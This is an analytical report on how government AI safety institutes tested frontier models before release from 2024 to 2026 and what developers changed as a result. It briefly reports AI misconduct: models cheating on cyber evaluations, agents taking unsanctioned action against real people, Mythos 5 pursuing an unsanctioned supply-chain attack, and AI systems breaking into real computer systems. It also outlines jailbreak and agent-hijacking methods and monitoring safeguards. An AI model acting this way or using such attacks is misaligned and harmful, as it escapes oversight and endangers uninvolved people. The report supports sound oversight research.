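Anthropic devoted one sentence of its October launch post to the government tests, writing that the two institutes had jointly tested the new model but giving no results. In the next paragraph, it reported that its own evaluation for catastrophic risks had found the ASL-2 standard still appropriate. ASL-2 is a level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the tests only briefly.

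Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) merged the two statements and said that Anthropic had worked with the institutes to ensure the model met the ASL-2 standard. Anthropic had said only that it had itself found that the model met the standard. As with the File Hippo article in June, the press gave the government testers a larger role than the developer had given them.

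Anthropic did add one safeguard with the October launch. It introduced new classifiers to detect misuse alongside "computer use", a feature that lets the model operate a computer by looking at the screen. The institutes probably did not prompt this, because their agents worked through typed commands and text files, and the joint report describes no test of the new feature. Anthropic also had its own reason to add classifiers, since it was about to let the model click buttons on customers' computers.

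The launch date also doesn't show whether testing affected the release. In June Anthropic had announced Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus for later in the year, but not a second Sonnet, so outsiders have no earlier plan to compare with the 22 October launch.

OpenAI disclosed even less about o1. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) said that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model before deployment and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". OpenAI already had the institutes' initial findings when it published the card on launch day, so it could have included at least the main results. Instead, readers had to wait to learn what the institutes had found.

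OpenAI did use the card to explain a change to o1's safeguards. Outside software developers could now attach their own instructions to every prompt their customers sent, which might have let the developers get around the model's restrictions. OpenAI therefore trained o1 to prioritize OpenAI's instructions over the developers', and the developers' over the users'. It attributed this change to the new feature and did not mention the institutes in connection with it.

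The institutes published the Sonnet report on 19 November, four weeks after the launch, and the o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the November publication was the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of a model. Publishing the Sonnet report before the launch might also have affected the release, because customers or legislators could have asked Anthropic about the model's safeguards before it went on sale.

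A company's silence is weak evidence that nothing changed, but here it deserves some weight because a developer looks responsible when it credits a government tester with an improvement. In 2025 Anthropic said that the institutes' tests had helped it strengthen the classifiers it used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. If the 2024 tests had led to a similar fix, the company would have had good reason to mention it.

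### Did the findings call for a change?

The argument against delaying the releases is that similar models were already public. On 21 October 2024, anyone who wanted prohibited help from an AI model could use the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been public for four months. UK AISI's main jailbreak worked on it almost every time. Postponing the upgraded version would have denied such a person only the difference between the two models, and the upgraded version solved just one more of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks. The argument is even stronger for o1, because the closely related o1-preview had been public since September and the institutes did not test o1 for weak safeguards.

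This is a good argument about a single launch, but it works poorly for a series, because if testers compare each new model only with the last few, every step can look small while the total increase becomes large. The comparison with human experts in biology is a better guide because human ability stays roughly constant. In that comparison, the upgraded Sonnet outperformed the experts on one kind of question and still trailed them on three.

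The other reading is that the testers found a serious weakness and the launch went ahead anyway. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a similar argument. It noted that Sonnet sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when given software tools, and that public jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. The group called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination" and wrote that in any other industry such a result would lead to a recall, a significant delay to future versions and a renewed effort on safety. It also wondered how models from less cautious companies would fare, since Anthropic was known for taking more care than most.

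The best reply is that the testers did not find this combination. The sequence questions were multiple choice and covered ordinary research, and US AISI did not test the model's knowledge of biological weapons. Someone trying to make a dangerous agent would also need laboratory protocols and cloning, and Sonnet scored well below the experts on both. The safeguard tests used different questions, and most of them did not check whether the answers were correct. The group combined two separate results to infer a danger that neither institute had measured. A recall also assumes that the product has failed a standard, and the institutes had not set one.

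The reply does not answer a narrower criticism, which is that two governments' testers told Anthropic before the launch that known techniques defeated its safeguards, and there is no public sign that it fixed them or explained why it didn't need to. It may have had good reasons. As the institutes themselves pointed out, every leading model could be jailbroken in 2024, and engineers had no reliable fix they could apply in a few weeks. Anthropic may also have judged that a model at its ASL-2 level could not do enough harm to justify delaying the launch. But that would have been the company's own judgement under its own policy, and the governments' findings had no visible influence on it.

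On the published record, the capability results gave little reason to change either launch. The safeguard result gave Anthropic a reason to change its launch, but the company apparently did not act on it. The main uncertainty is in biology, because UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models. These may include tests closer to real weapons than the public questions US AISI used. Reassuring findings would support the decision to launch on schedule, but alarming ones would make the launches much harder to defend, or might have led the developers to make changes that neither they nor the institute wished to describe.

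## How much time the testers had, and which version they tested

In both of their 2024 joint reports, US AISI and UK AISI say they had "a limited period of access" for testing, but they don't give the number of days. Both times they tested a pre-launch version, which may have differed from what customers got. Time and version matter because a developer can act only on findings that arrive before launch and apply to the product it is about to ship.

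### From first access to a repair

Testers spend much of a testing window getting the tests to work. The institutes first ran each model on practice tasks, separate from the ones that counted, and checked the results for faults that made the model look weaker than it was. They then adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full set and wrote up the findings. With Sonnet, they were still fixing bugs in a few tasks at the last stage. With o1, US AISI and UK AISI found faults after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

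Testers can't safely skip reading the records of what a model did during a test. The main figure UK AISI reports from its tests before launch is the share of tasks a model solved, and its staff warn in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that software bugs can distort such figures. A model that fails because a program didn't load gets the same score as a model that lacks the skill. Models can also score too high by cheating. In July 2026 the institute announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

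UK AISI estimates that even its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. The developer then has to reproduce any problem the tests found, fix it and send the model back for retesting. If the report takes two weeks, the developer has one week left for this work when testers get three weeks of access before launch, and possibly no time when they get two.

A late finding is also harder to act on. A jailbreak found in the first week of testing may take a few days' work on a classifier to fix, but fixing one found in the last week may mean postponing the launch. Since neither institute can order a postponement, the developer will probably ship on time and fix the problem afterwards. With a short testing window, a finding that would have changed the release can therefore end up changing the product only after release.

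Errors in a rushed test mostly make a model look safer than it is. The two institutes expected users, who have more time, to get better performance from both models than their testers had, and to bypass Sonnet's safeguards more thoroughly. The institutes planned longer tests after release, when the results could no longer affect the launch.

### Checkpoints that differ from the product

It is hard to tell how much the tested version of Sonnet differed from the final one. In their report, the institutes warn that they tested a pre-deployment version, but elsewhere they say they tested the model on sale. They also give two different dates for its release, 10 October and 22 October.

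The tested version of o1 differed more clearly from the released product. Its missing protections may have made it more likely than the product to help with harmful requests, while its trouble with software tools may have made it less capable. The testers changed their own software to help the model recover from errors, but they could not know how well a version without these faults would have done.

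OpenAI had a similar problem with its own tests. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote that the company had not run some of its published benchmarks on the released version of o1. Roon added that this version should be better than the tested checkpoint.

UK AISI continued this practice in November 2025, when it tested what it called a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the institute's first published results on Mythos Preview came from the older checkpoint. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker must work through in many steps. Readers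 of the first results would have underestimated what the newer checkpoint could do, though changes in the test may explain part of the difference between the two checkpoints' results.

Testing an early version does give the testers more time. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the one that would ship, though it conceded that nobody knew how to define "similar enough". Testing proxies seems worthwhile for measuring ability, provided that the testers repeat a few of the hardest tasks on the final version. It is riskier for safeguards, because a developer may change a classifier or a setting days before launch, and an attack that failed before the change may work after it.

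### The 2025 reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and testing groups had recently been given "just days" to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts six months for GPT-4 with days for o3, a model OpenAI was about to release. People involved also described the tests as less thorough.

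OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tools and tests of "near final" models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Automation can cut weeks of question-and-answer tests to days, so a shorter testing period does not always mean a weaker test. But it saves less time on reading records and on expert red teaming, and a "near final" model may still differ from the version released.

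These reports are limited evidence about government testing because they cover OpenAI's safety testing as a whole and give no separate figure for the institutes. The six months of GPT-4 testing also came before either institute existed, so the comparison does not show that government testers lost time. However, it shows that a developer competing with others may shorten its tests, and the institutes depend on the same timetable.

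Later that year, UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in repeated rounds, with access to helpful-only versions and to the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. This is much better access than the institutes had to o1, but it does not show whether the testers received the final versions weeks or days before launch.

### What a larger computing budget reveals

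Testers can also run short of computing power. They usually cap how many tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, an agent may use in one attempt at a task. In 2024, US AISI used a simpler cap, ending each attempt at a hacking challenge after 100 messages. Such caps probably had little effect on results at the time, because many models got stuck early and a higher cap seldom helped them.

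This changed with models from about November 2025. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

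UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, expresses the effect of a larger token cap in human working time. The institute measured hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The estimated trend in progress across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper with the larger cap.

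A token cap can completely hide an ability. One of the cyber ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 2.5 million would have correctly reported that no model finished, but the report would have badly misled readers about what the models could do with more tokens.

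The effect extends beyond hacking. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found gains in mathematics, software work and difficult academic questions. According to the institute's summary, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering performance by about 25%. But on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see if it fails. The institute notes that other researchers' results suggest the gains may not hold for all software tasks.

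These findings matter for releases because developers and governments use a model's measured ability to decide how much protection it needs. UK AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. If testers stop at two million tokens, they miss that ability, and the result gives the developer no reason to add safeguards or limit access.

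A short window doesn't always mean a small budget. An institute with enough computing capacity could do a good deal of testing in a few days by running many attempts at once, and the cost is modest. In the March experiments, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the institute's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550.

Testers can't shorten a single long attempt by dividing it among several machines, though, because each step depends on the one before. In their main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 90 minutes for one response from a model, and an attempt may need many responses. Longer attempts also produce longer records for staff to read. If the staff find a fault in the software, as they did with o1, they must start the long attempts again.

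UK AISI is trying to reduce this burden. It has released one tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps staff follow an agent's work. It is also looking for ways to predict the result of a resource-intensive test from smaller ones. Until such predictions are reliable, the best safeguard is for testers to publish results at several budgets. Readers can then see whether the score was still rising when testing stopped, in which case the model could probably have done more.

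### Access that does not depend on one window

The best way to deal with a short testing window is to start testing long before it opens. In September 2025, Anthropic described such an arrangement with both institutes. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers received systems at several stages of development and could work on early safeguards while Anthropic was still building them.

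Continuing access removes several of the delays. The testers have already connected their software and learned how the classifiers behave, so they don't need to spend the first week on that. A flaw they report in March may still be easy to repair before a launch in June. They can also keep testing a safeguard that the company uses across several models, so the launch date of any one model matters less. This is probably why the best-documented repairs come from testing with continuing access.

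Continuing access is less helpful for learning what a new model can do, because some abilities may appear only in the last stage of training, and testers still need to receive the final version in time. It also rests on the same voluntary agreements as a single test, so it depends on the company remaining willing to provide it.

Sometimes the public learns only whether an institute had any access to a model. In September 2026, Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports both cases. The table lists them with the earlier ones.

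| Model or system | Testers | Time, as described | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI | Finished before launch | Not specified | Anthropic's launch post |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | "Limited" | Pre-deployment version | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1, December 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI | "Limited" | Early version without all protections, with faults in tool use | US AISI and UK AISI |
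| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK AISI | Repeated rounds | Included helpful-only versions | Burges Salmon |
| Anthropic's systems, 2025 | UK AISI and CAISI | Continuing | Several stages of development | eWeek |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Not specified | Pre-release snapshot | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI | Not specified | Two checkpoints | McFadyen and colleagues |
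| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Before release | Not specified | Mint |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access by September | None | Mint |

None of these descriptions gives a number of days. The best-known figure, the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order, is a maximum for a separate procedure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether testers who had more time brought about more changes, which would be the most direct evidence on whether time matters. The institutes could easily improve this by publishing the dates of first access and of their first report, which would reveal nothing about weapons or a company's technology.

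### The interruptions of 2026

Access became less dependable in the second half of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations in July. By then, AI systems had got into real computer systems without permission in a series of incidents. A halt can be a sensible precaution, since a badly isolated hacking test may harm uninvolved people. But it also leaves outside testers less time in a field where models were improving quickly, and a developer that launches a model during a halt has fewer outside findings to act on.

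UK AISI also had an incident, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and ..." during what it called a routine cyber evaluation. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack on software that other people rely on. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained. Testers now have to check that a model can't escape the test, as well as that the test works. If they don't do this before the testing window opens, it will use up their testing time.

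The other interruption came from the White House, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, Politico reported on 24 September 2026. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

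The request's effect is uncertain. Mint inferred that Anthropic had complied because UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, which could reflect compliance or a separate decision. UK AISI did receive GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the official's account if American testers had seen it first, since the request concerned the order of testing and was not a ban. The British government played down the effect and stressed that it was working closely with Washington.

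The order of testing matters when the launch date is fixed. In 2024 the two institutes tested at the same time. If the American review comes first and takes two of the three weeks a developer allows, the British testers get one week, the minimum for their quickest tests with a report. If the American centre conducts that review, the better-funded British institute's schedule would also depend on a much smaller organisation. A staged release would reduce this problem, because British findings could still arrive before the model reached the general public.

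On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which got no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute's publications to 26 October include no new test of an unreleased model, but two weeks is too short to expect one. The reversal allows developers to share their models but does not require it, so they again decide whether British testers see a model before launch, and how long before.

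## What developers say they changed after government testing

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of weaknesses that government testers had found in their products and of the repairs that followed. These are the two fullest accounts of their kind. Nearly all the repairs were to safeguards, mostly ones meant to prevent biological misuse. OpenAI clearly made one group of repairs, to ChatGPT Agent, before the product launched. For most of the others, an outsider can't tell whether the repair came before or after a launch.

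### Anthropic's classifiers

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 standard, one level stricter than the ASL-2 standard it had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stricter protections, but it could not rule this out. It said at the time that the new safeguards were narrowly aimed at stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and especially from using a universal jailbreak to get one dangerous answer after another.

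Anthropic relies mainly on screening systems it calls constitutional classifiers. An attacker has to get the model to answer without the classifier detecting the attack. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how this is easier if the model understands a disguised request and the weaker screening system does not. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if its developer doesn't also improve the screening.

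CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers before Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 launched, and they continued afterwards. Anthropic gives five examples of what they found:

- Misleading text in a prompt could get a request past an early classifier. Anthropic patched this.
- A universal jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them. This finding led the company to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguard architecture.
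- Ciphers and similar disguises hid forbidden requests. Anthropic improved its detection of them.
- Other universal jailbreaks scattered harmful content among harmless material. Anthropic made "targeted improvements" to its filters.
- The testers built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response in September.

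Anthropic's restructuring is the largest change in either company's account. Unlike a patch for a single attack, a new architecture can stop many attacks that the testers never tried. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the decision to the severity of the jailbreak, while Anthropic said it wanted to address the whole class of weakness behind the attack.

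Anthropic did not describe the new design or say when it introduced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) may describe the same change. It presents classifiers that judge a model's answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. But the redesigned classifiers also need less computing power and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic would have wanted both improvements without any government test, and the paper's conclusion does not mention the institutes.

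Whether the government testers changed the protections Opus 4 launched with depends on when Anthropic restructured the safeguards. If it did so in the summer of 2025 rather than the spring, they improved a product that was already on sale.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's experts examined whether an outsider could take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent while it was working for someone else. They found two previously unknown security flaws of a traditional kind. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

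CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. Its staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI says that the testers reported the attack immediately and that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

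CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had dismissed the flaws as useless, but OpenAI's post attributes this view to CAISI. The difference affects how much credit the testers deserve. If OpenAI had already known about the flaws and decided to leave them, only CAISI's persistence would explain the repair. OpenAI's post gives no sign that the company already knew about them.

This is the most precisely described repair in either account, with the attack's success rate and the time the fix took, but OpenAI made it after the launch. If CAISI's experts had finished the attack during their early access, OpenAI could probably have made the same one-day repair before any customer used the product.

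### Biological safeguards at OpenAI

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Besides training its models to refuse harmful requests and banning accounts, OpenAI screens conversations in both products in two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, the monitor, which determines whether the user may see an answer.

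The testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get through all of these safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened its prototypes between rounds of testing. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI also shared its internal policy on biological content and switched off the account bans that would have interrupted the testers' work.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, contains the best record of a fix made before launch. The testers started with o3, an older OpenAI model, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven, and it praised UK AISI's work in particular. The card connects the findings to patches OpenAI made before launch, so government testing affected this release.

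There is less evidence on whether the patches worked. OpenAI wrote that it would share the updated system with the testers "for further testing", so no outsider had confirmed the full set of patches by launch. The testers may well have retried some of the attacks during the four rounds, but OpenAI does not report the results.

The GPT-5 system card shows a less complete repair. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making it less capable, although the monitor still flagged the answers. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched". OpenAI was still fixing this weakness when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, the launch date reported by SC Media.

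OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have triggered many warnings while developing this jailbreak and eventually been banned. The newsletter post *ChatGPT Agent* questions whether bans are effective, since an attacker can use several accounts. OpenAI has measures to detect this, but UK AISI worked with bans switched off, so its main tests could not show how well those measures work. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a careless amateur but much less so for a patient group.

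In September, OpenAI added that UK AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training. The testers also found configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone would have missed. OpenAI does not say whether every report led to a fix, or whether it had finished patching GPT-5 by then.

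Both institutes also tested what GPT-5 could do in biology, chemistry and hacking, but OpenAI attributes no change to those results. METR, a nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the model for other dangers. It said that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it got access, because the dangers it studied can arise while a company is using a model internally.

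### The repairs compared

The table lists the repairs described in both accounts and in the two system cards. Some of the OpenAI rows may overlap, since the seven attacks could be among the dozen or more reports.

| What the testers found | Before or after launch | What changed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text that got past an early Anthropic classifier | Not dated | Anthropic patched it | Anthropic |
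| A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations | Not dated | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Anthropic |
| Ciphers and similar disguises | Not dated | Better detection | Anthropic |
| Universal jailbreaks that scattered harmful content | Not dated | Changes to filters | Anthropic |
| A universal jailbreak improved by an automated system | Probably after, as Anthropic called it recent in September | Repair under way | Anthropic |
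| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, combined with hijacking | After | Fixed within one business day | OpenAI |
| Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards | Before | All patched, with further testing to come | OpenAI |
| A jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards | Before | Patch unfinished at launch | OpenAI |
| Configuration errors that let content avoid moderation | Between May and August 2025 | Changes to product settings | OpenAI |
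| Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems | Between May and August 2025 | A stronger monitoring system | OpenAI |

Two rows show a finding clearly made before a launch, and only the seven attacks led to a repair that the developer says it completed before the launch. Several of the undated repairs may also have come before a launch. The last column names only the developers. The institutes have confirmed the work in general terms but have not published the details of any of these repairs.

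### How much harder jailbreaks have become

If repairs like these work, attackers should need more time to break newer systems. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that made the older system answer forbidden biological questions, and more than seven hours to find one for the newer system, about 40 times as long.

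The testers broke the older system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes do not include the time spent inventing it. For the newer system, an easy public attack was no longer enough and they had to develop their own, but one expert could still break the system in about a working day. The comparison covers two systems, with one time for each.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. A more experienced team probably needs less time for the same attack, so the figure could understate the improvement as well as overstate it.

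The progress was also narrow. Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The UK government announced the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". UK AISI's report does not name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer, so the figure does not necessarily show that one company's new model was 40 times harder to break than its last.

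Government testing is only part of the reason for this growth. UK AISI attributes the progress to safeguards that several companies added, including new training methods, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The institute's tests contributed to the last of these, as did tests by many other people. The classifiers were Anthropic's own defence, which government testers helped to improve.

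Improvements in general ability probably don't explain why models became harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies concluded that the large gains came from targeted investment by companies.

Isolating the effect of government testing would require comparing two developers who invested equally in safeguards, only one of whom worked with the institutes. Nobody has published such a comparison, and other comparisons between developers could mislead because the companies that spend most on safeguards may also cooperate most closely with testers. A simpler method would be to measure how long an attack on one product takes before and after a round of repairs. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards were "substantially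 strengthened" during their work together and universal attacks eventually required sophisticated techniques, but neither organization has published how long the attacks took.

### How far to trust the accounts

The accounts include details a company would be unlikely to invent. OpenAI admitted that an attacker could take over its new product about half the time, and that it launched GPT-5 before finishing a fix. Anthropic disclosed that an automated system had recently defeated its safeguards. A company that wanted only good publicity could have thanked the institutes in one sentence, as Anthropic did when it launched the upgraded Sonnet in 2024. Inventing a fix would also be risky, because staff at two government institutes would know it was false.

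The institutes have partly confirmed these accounts. Davies said that his team had worked with both companies to find, report and fix "a number of attacks". UK AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont 2025) that the institute's biological tests with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". This is compatible with the companies' accounts, since OpenAI counted more than a dozen reports and Anthropic gave only examples.

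OpenAI, Anthropic, NIST and the AI Security Institute all endorse the general account that government testing led to fixes, but the evidence for any particular fix comes from the company that made it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts and adds no findings of its own. The AI Security Institute did much the same on the day the posts came out.

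Both companies also have an interest in presenting the testing as useful. OpenAI lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits of the work, and customers are more likely to buy a product that government experts have tested. The companies chose which examples to publish, and neither describes a finding that it decided not to act on. If testers had recommended something expensive, such as withholding a feature for several months, these posts would be unlikely to mention it.

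The lack of measurements is a more serious weakness. Anthropic gives no figures. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that its monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a set of difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, but it gave no score for that version on the same set. The GPT-5 card repeats the July figure because OpenAI used the same monitoring models and did not retest them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the work between July and August changed the catch rate.

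A model can pass a retest and still be vulnerable, because a patch may stop the attack that testers reported but do little against a close variant. NIST reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the original, but the success rate rose dramatically when government testers designed new attacks for it. Criticizing OpenAI's system card, the post *ChatGPT Agent* similarly objected that once the company has fixed every weakness the testers found, nobody knows how hard it is to find another. *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity group NTI, praised the card's transparency but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse.

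Developers could close some of these gaps without helping attackers by giving the date of each repair and testing the old and new safeguards on the same set of attacks. Anthropic has already published a detailed list of what the Fable 5 classifiers are and are not designed to stop, which is arguably more informative to an attacker than a date or a percentage would be.

Neither company claims that a government test delayed a launch, limited who could use a product or led it to release a different model. This silence is some evidence that no such change occurred, since a company could have cited a postponed launch to show the cooperation's value, though investors might not have welcomed the news. The GPT-5 card is better evidence, since it shows that a jailbreak through every layer of protection did not stop OpenAI from launching before the fix was ready.

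### Would other testers have found the same flaws?

Government testers were a small part of a large effort. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards, and CyberScoop reported more than 9,000 hours for all the adversarial testing of GPT-5. Anthropic's safeguards report for Opus 4 lists the company's own testers, a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws) and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the first version of its safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect" and planned to keep improving them. Both companies would have been repairing their safeguards in 2025 without government help.

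People outside government also find similar flaws. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal tests uncovered a new class of hijacking attack on Atlas, its AI browser. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that Zenity Labs, a private security team, found a critical flaw in another OpenAI agent product. A team like Zenity Labs could plausibly have found the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent, though perhaps months later, and a criminal might have found them first.

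The GPT-5 card offers a better comparison, because several groups attacked the same model's biological safeguards before it launched:

- The research organisation FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week. It found a possible way past the monitoring system, but the answers were much worse.
- Nineteen contractors with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three.
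- People on Gray Swan's public platform made 28,367 attempts, of which 277 produced high-quality reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It judged the other two to be grading errors.

Of the groups OpenAI describes, only UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer with no report of this loss of quality. The ChatGPT Agent card reports a similar difference, with FAR.AI finding three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and the government testers finding seven universal attacks. Sixteen biosafety specialists made 179 submissions for the same product, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched those or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

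This is fairly good evidence that the government testers found weaknesses that others had missed, but weaker evidence that only a government could have found them. UK AISI had been working with OpenAI since May and could read the monitor's reasoning, which OpenAI says made the testing more efficient. A private firm with the same access and several months might have done as well. Anthropic argues that governments add knowledge of intelligence and national security. It also argues that bug bounties bring in many varied reports while specialist teams find the subtler attacks. Both claims seem plausible, but none of the repairs described visibly depended on classified knowledge.

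Government testers found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent early enough for OpenAI to patch them before launch. Other testers had the product in the same period, and OpenAI does not report that any of them found the same seven. A bug bounty that found these flaws after launch could have led to the same repairs, but not in time to change the version OpenAI first released.

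## Test results published in 2026, compared with the releases they concerned

In 2026 developers began to limit who could use their strongest models, mainly because the models had become very good at hacking. This is a much bigger change to a release than patching a classifier. UK AISI published test results on several models released that year, including two that their developers had restricted. On the public evidence, the developers based those restrictions mostly on their own tests, and the institute's results confirmed decisions they had already made. UK AISI also found a fault in GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before its launch, and OpenAI released the model on the terms it had already announced.

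### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. The company claimed that the model was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

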